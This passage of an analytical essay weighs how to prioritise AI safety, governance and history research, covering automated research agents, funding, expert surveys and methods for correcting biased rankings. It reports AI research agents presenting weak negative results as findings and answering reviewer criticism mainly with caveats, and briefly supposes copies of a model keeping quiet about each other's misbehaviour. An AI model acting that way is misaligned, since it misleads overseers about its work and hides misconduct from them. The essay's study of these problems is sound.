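The agents' failures were mainly errors of judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small datasets, gave them up too quickly, and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

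Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one test, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Which results can people check?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the difference between these experiments matters. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can still do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

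Deciding whether a new model is safe to release can be such a task. Nobody can safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. If they judge wrongly, they may discover the mistake only after release.

Large amounts of AI-written research could make this worse. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would clear the model if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Studies written by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Training on human approval also tends to leave in the errors that human reviewers miss.

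All four fields contain tasks of both kinds:

| Field | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Whether training reduces a known fault | Whether a new model is safe overall |
| Decision theory | Whether a proof is valid | Whether its assumptions fit real AI systems |
| History | Whether a quotation matches the document | Whether a past case resembles AI closely enough |
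| Political science | Whether a cost calculation is correct | Whether a law or treaty will work |

Tasks that are easier to automate make up a larger share of the work in engineering and mathematics than in history and politics, where people may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right. Technical safety and the mathematical part of decision theory should therefore gain from automation first.

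That lowers the value of doing the easier tasks by hand, but not the value of directing research. Suppose a problem's difficulty, on the earlier log-uniform model, lies between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. If it has received 1,000 years of work and AI systems add the equivalent of 9,000 more, an extra year of the same work then raises the chance of success by only a tenth as much as before. But someone who makes all the work 20% more productive by directing it better adds about 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total is 1,000 years or 10,000.

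People may direct automated research most usefully by choosing what to measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 30 automated searches that started from human ideas did no better than 30 with automatically chosen starting points. But searches that used only one test produced improvements that didn't generalise, so somebody had to assemble a varied set of tests. Automated researchers also can't work on a fault this way until somebody has written a test for it.

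This gives theorists a shorter route to practical use. A decision theorist who suspects that copies of a model will keep quiet about each other's misbehaviour can help design a test for this silence without first finishing a theory of rational choice. Automated researchers can then look for training that reduces it. Such a project might take months, although it would use only a small part of decision theory.

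### Tools for judgement and coordination

AI could also help the people who make decisions. Forecasting systems could warn officials of new dangers, and negotiation software could search thousands of possible agreements for one that both sides prefer to a race. An AI inspector might examine a rival's laboratory and report only whether the rival had broken a treaty. If both governments trusted the inspector, it would ease the inspection problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

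Companies will probably build many of these tools eventually, because customers will pay for them. The argument for speeding them up is that, while AI is advancing quickly, even a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant for. Unlike a pause, speeding up a tool doesn't require a rival's agreement. People can do it by collecting training data, writing tests of the tool's quality, or preparing institutions to use it.

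Supporters of this approach suggested in March 2025 that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on it. A sympathetic critic preferred about 5%. He expected businesses and politicians to pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, and thought safety researchers should concentrate on automating their own work. The tools could also do harm, for example by helping a small group seize power or make its threats more credible.

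Historians and political scientists could give developers records of past negotiations to test these tools on, including what each side knew and what mistakes it made. Their work would then be useful even if no official read it.

### People and money

In 2025 about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. Governance, advocacy and other non-technical work had about 500, up from 100. These estimates cover organisations that identify with AI safety, so they leave out many academics and Chinese institutes. Within technical safety, interpretability had about 120 people and agent foundations about eight. The estimates have no separate category for history.

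Funding has grown faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also includes other funders, and its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice. The totals aren't divided among the four fields.

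Large individual grants give some idea of where the money goes. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. It also gave an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The second grant shows that theoretical work can still attract money after MIRI's change of course, but not that funders have returned to decision theory.

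If a field ends up with three times the total funding people expected, an extra dollar is worth a third as much under the neglectedness formula. But an experienced researcher may become more valuable, because money and skilled people are complements. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main limit is staff time.

AI safety research fellowships expect to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, more than three times the number who worked full-time on technical safety in 2025. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a newcomer who narrowly wins a place may have little impact beyond what the next applicant would have had.

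A field's small size alone is a poor reason to enter it, even though there is less competition. Agent foundations is about a fifteenth the size of interpretability partly because MIRI lost hope in it. Historians of existential risk may be scarce because funders have overlooked them, or because few decision-makers would use their findings. A funder could find out which by funding a few studies that a particular official or company has asked for.

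## How far can rankings of research be trusted?

A funder who can't tell whether a field is neglected or merely unpromising could ask people who know the research to rank it. Existing rankings of work on AI differ, partly because they were made to answer different questions, and none compares history, politics and technical research.

### One expert's scores

In his 2020 essay, Critch scored ten areas of computer science on how much contributing to them helps existential safety and how much people learn by studying them. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. All the scores are out of 10, and he calls them "entirely subjective".

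| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reducing side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
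| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Agent foundations, which includes decision theory, ranks seventh for helpfulness and first for education. A student choosing what to read might therefore put decision theory first, while a funder using the same table might put it well down the list. Critch thinks the field could help a great deal if researchers aim it at real ethical problems, but that other results could do harm, for example if advertisers came to understand human decisions well enough to control public opinion.

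The scores also depend on Critch's view that technical research helps mainly by making governance demands achievable. Someone who rejects that view would probably score accountability and fairness lower.

Scores like these go out of date. If one multiplies Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect, which he doesn't do himself, interpretability ranks second on the 2020 scores but only joint fifth on those he forecast for 2030. The forecast looks reasonable so far, given how many people now work on interpretability.

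### What larger groups prefer

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 did so. The raters said on a scale of 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area they chose:

- Importance: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
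- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives an area's "promise", with a maximum of 25. These are the results for six of the areas, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
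| Testing for help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

Practical tests and monitoring ranked highest, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked lowest. But the scoring definitions favour work that produces benefits within two years, and they set a low threshold for severe harm, so an area that could prevent human extinction can score no higher for importance than one that could prevent an accident killing 200 people. The multiplied scores also don't measure how much risk a dollar removes, because nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" means twice the benefit or a thousand times as much.

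When an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts which research direction would reduce existential risk most, six named interpretability, while two spoke against it. Four named tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four named governance research or technical work that supports it. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine succeeding without interpretability. Ajeya Cotra thought researchers had much more traction on behavioural tests, which might get people 85% of the way. With so few experts, the order could change if two of them answered differently.

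For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Max Räuker and Michael Aird asked 229 people in late 2022 how they would feel about money going to each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. They share the ratings under a policy that limits what readers may pass on, which makes the ratings harder to criticise in public. In a discussion of the survey, a team member warned that it preceded ChatGPT and later events that opened new opportunities for policy, so readers may notice odd omissions.

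A ranking of policy goals also depends on which danger people fear. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues consider takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. Someone worried mainly about takeover might want a few careful organisations to control advanced AI, which would alarm someone worried about concentrated power.

Experts can also agree on many practices without ranking them, so a funder who can afford only one still has to choose among them. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support among 51 experts for many safety and governance practices, including outside audits and testing before release.

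### Ranking risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. They made each estimate twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

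These efforts lowered the estimate for dangerous capabilities from about 22% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive races from about 17% to 7%. The ten-point falls may not reflect the value of working on each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't show whether a large fall means that a risk is easy to reduce or only that it was high to begin with. The experts may also have imagined different efforts from one another, since the description was deliberately brief.

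The study is still somewhat useful to a funder considering political work. The experts expected that pragmatic efforts would reduce the danger from races. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This suggests that technical and political work are both needed, but it doesn't show which should get the next dollar, and it provides no evidence about history.

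Even the ranking of risks depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when people with relevant expertise rated how severe each risk was.

### Six researchers and fifteen works

Most of these studies ask people to rate items one at a time. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) instead asked six researchers in effective altruism how many times as valuable one piece of research was as another. Each spent one or two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

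An app showed raters two works at a time and sorted the works by merging short ordered lists into longer ones, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But the app did not make the sizes of the differences between works consistent.

The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the rankings but disagreed on how much more valuable some work was than other work. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so he rated the best work about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6. The average was 7.6, or a ratio of about 40 million.

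Such ratios aren't necessarily absurd. Leech argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a hundred thousand times as many readers as a short unfinished wiki article, dealt with an issue a thousand times as important and made a thousand times as many new points. Multiplying these gives a factor of 100 billion. But a commenter pointed to an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five. The size of the ratio matters for a budget, because a funder might divide money between two projects if one is twice as good as the other, but not if it is a million times as good.

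Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. In another case, two chains of comparisons linking the same pair of works gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

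Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a standard unit of research value, but the answers were too inconsistent. He thinks people would probably do better with more time. One of the six, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply. He argued that most of the impact depends on whether a few specific things happen, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report.

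### Combining inconsistent answers

Sempere combined the answers with the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. He chose one work as the reference and gave it a value of 1. He then followed every chain of comparisons from another work to the reference that moved steadily up or steadily down the order. In his example, three chains imply that work B is 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, so its value is

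(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The geometric mean suits ratios because "100 times as good" and "100 times as bad" cancel out. The geometric mean of 100 and 1/100 is 1, whereas the ordinary average is about 50.

But this method gives a long chain as much weight as a direct comparison, although a long chain contains more judgements that could be wrong. For Yagudin's first and fourth works, the two ratios of 400 and 33 would combine to about 115. Jonas Moss later wrote a post on the statistics of such experiments, and Ryan Carey suggested a method that deals with this problem. Carey would place every work on a logarithmic scale and choose the positions that fit the stated comparisons as closely as possible. If *v* is a work's position and *r* is the stated ratio between works *i* and *j*, one minimises the sum of

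(*vᵢ* − *vⱼ* − log *rᵢⱼ*)²

over all the comparisons. Applied to Yagudin's four comparisons alone, this makes the first work about 62 times as valuable as the fourth. The direct comparison gets three times as much weight as the chain, because the chain has three steps.

Neither method can correct an error that all the researchers share. Both also fail for harmful research, because its value is negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

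### Comparing political and technical grants

Sempere's second experiment, reported in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), came closer to comparing different fields. Six researchers estimated the value of nine grants after they had been made. The grants included technical research at Berkeley and Stanford, a series of policy seminars, and research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, but none was specifically for history.

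The researchers used two methods. One was similar to the earlier app. In the other, they compared grants of the same kind with one another, then compared a representative of each kind with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave ranges that they were 90% confident contained the true values. For many grants, the ranges the same person gave using the two methods didn't overlap.

One researcher then attributed 71% of the total value of all nine grants to the Oxford grant, which made up less than 11% of the money. This strongly favours political research, but it is one person's judgement of one grant. The grant may also have been unusually successful, since the Oxford group became GovAI, whose founder, Dafoe, later took a senior strategy job at DeepMind.

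The group mostly agreed after an hour's discussion, but overlapping ranges are a weak test of agreement when the ranges are wide, and one person's final range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. He suggests asking a separate group to make its own estimates.

For important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate each step between a grant and its effect. His quick attempt for GovAI assumed a 12% chance of very capable AI before 2030, a 30% chance that someone would build it in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder, and a five-point improvement in the chance that things go well. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.16 percentage point reduction in existential risk. Sempere gives half that, apparently because he also multiplied by the original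 50% chance that things go well. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, his estimate rose to 0.52 points. Such estimates are very rough, but readers can check each step and find mistakes.

### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

The option at the top of a ranking is usually worse than its score suggests, because errors in its favour helped put it there. Suppose 76 research areas all deserve a score of 3.5, but their average ratings are typically off by half a point. The highest will score about 4.7 by luck alone. O'Brien and colleagues had enough ratings to rank 76 areas, and the top-ranked area's importance score came from three people. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from first place to sixth.

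A funder can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate is

average + *w* × (estimate − average), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the fields' true values and *E* is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true values typically differ from the average by half an order of magnitude. A poorly understood field is estimated to be 100 times as valuable as the average, with a typical error of one order of magnitude. Its *w* is 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 2.5 times the average. A better-understood field is estimated to be 10 times as valuable as the average, with a typical error of a quarter of an order of magnitude. Its *w* is 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 6.3 times the average, and it now ranks above the first field.

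This is a reason to prefer well-understood work. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, correcting them shrinks the gaps between fields without changing their order, so spreading money over several fields gives up less risk reduction than the original ranking implied.

Someone who agrees with Leech about how widely research varies can object that the correction is too severe. If true values typically differ from the average by three orders of magnitude, *w* for the poorly understood field rises to 0.9, and the field still looks about 63 times as good as average. How much to distrust a ranking therefore depends on how much fields really differ, which is what the ranking was supposed to show.

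### Experts and their own fields

People tend to choose a field because they think it matters, and working in it gives them further reasons to think so. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who were main authors on important papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. The replies were anonymous, so nobody could check whether people favoured their own specialities. In Sempere's first experiment, Zhang valued one of his own posts much more highly than the other participants did, but he gave another of his posts one of the lower ratings it received.

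This bias matters more if some fields have more raters. Suppose 40 engineers and 10 historians each give their own field 8 out of 10 and the other field 5. Engineering averages 7.4 and history 5.6, even though the two groups are equally biased. If each group rates only its own field, the fields tie at 8. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that assigning experts to their own areas would at least make the bias more even across areas.

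A funder could give each field's raters equal total weight, or look separately at the scores from raters outside the field, though outsiders may overlook its best work because they don't know it. If nobody can remove the bias against small fields, the funder has a reason to spread money across fields, since a small field may rank low only because few of its members voted.

### Effects that nobody can predict

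A ranking based on existential risk also assumes that people can foresee the effects of research. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt this, besides the lack of accurate forecasts beyond a century. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, forecasts get worse over longer periods, and small changes in a complex system can have large effects later.

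Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Their value depends on how much better the state is, how much people can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would otherwise have lasted. In a simple model that combines the last two factors, the world has a chance *r* of losing the improvement each year and would otherwise have a chance *q* of gaining it each year. The improvement then makes a difference for an average of 1/(*r* + *q*) years.

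For example, a political reform might have a 2% yearly chance of repeal and a 3% yearly chance of passing later without the campaign. The campaign then makes a difference for 20 years on average. Humanity has practically no chance of coming back after extinction, so *q* is practically zero for work that prevents it. If the yearly risk of extinction in later years is 0.2%, the difference lasts 500 years on average. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger objection to broad political reform for the sake of the distant future than to work that prevents extinction soon.

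Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomically good outcomes. Someone who won't rely on such probabilities can still use Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument, which mainly counts benefits to people already alive. Doubt about relying on tiny probabilities favours well-understood work with few steps between the research and its effect, and with results that people can check within a few years.

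The value of the future cancels out of a comparison between fields only if they all save equally good futures. Trammell points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that they may not. An asteroid could destroy a peaceful civilisation as easily as a violent one, but a world war is more likely to destroy a violent one. If worlds saved from war would have futures half as good on average as those of worlds saved from asteroids, work on preventing war would have to remove twice as much risk to be worth as much.

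Some readers replied that we can learn little about the distant future from a narrowly avoided war, because people behave differently in different circumstances and many dangers arise by accident. One guessed that a careful analysis would shift some effort from nuclear weapons to AI, but doubted that the analysis would be worth more than a few days.

### When the chosen work does harm

A ranking of benefits can put harmful research first. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried that research on forecasting capabilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build more capable systems, which could offset the gain in safety. In Sempere's second experiment, the researchers disagreed about how harmful a grant could be. One person's final range for a grant was −16 to 54, which left open whether it would do good or harm.

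Diversification may make this problem worse. Suppose each of ten projects has an independent 2% chance of causing some irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous method. Funding all ten then carries an 18% risk of such harm. Spreading money reduces the risk of spending it all on something useless, but a single bad project can do the harm however small its share of the budget. The possibility of harm is therefore a reason to favour work whose side effects people understand and projects they can stop in time.

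### Are the assumptions too narrow?

Even a ranking free of random errors could be wrong if everyone who made it shared the same mistaken assumptions. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk has this problem because a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. This approach combines the hope that people will develop into something better than humans, the view that the best outcome contains the greatest total well-being, and the belief that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They add that few people hold all three views, and that the main research centres are in a few elite places and depend on very rich donors.

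A ranking of research can depend on how existential catastrophe is defined. On Bostrom's definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this definition has to count the risk that a permanent ban on advanced AI would cause such stagnation, and so will value political work towards a ban less than someone who cares only about preventing extinction.

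Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods, including basing decisions on expected value and using simple models that treat each threat separately. They fear "response risk", the danger that scholars recommend actions that do more harm than good. They want researchers to learn from fields such as disaster risk reduction and climate science, try a wider range of approaches, and let more people judge the results.

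Defenders of the field can reply that extinction is terrible on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp accept that different moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, but deny that these reasons justify giving the distant future overwhelming priority. They also acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be correct. The public could be wrong about how AI systems work, so a vote can't replace technical knowledge.

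Their criticism is a strong argument for consulting different kinds of people, because asking more people of the same kind does little to remove shared errors. Suppose each researcher's estimate is typically off by an order of magnitude, and half of the variance in these errors comes from assumptions they all share. Averaging six researchers' estimates reduces the typical error to 0.76 orders of magnitude, but averaging 600 reduces it only to 0.71.

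The need for diverse approaches conflicts with the preference for well-understood work, because a field usually best understands the approaches it already uses. A funder can reduce this conflict by trying unfamiliar approaches in small projects that are easy to stop. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the study of extinction from moral questions about it suggests a way to divide the work. A panel of ordinary citizens could decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, and researchers with different methods could then estimate how much each project changes the probability of those outcomes.
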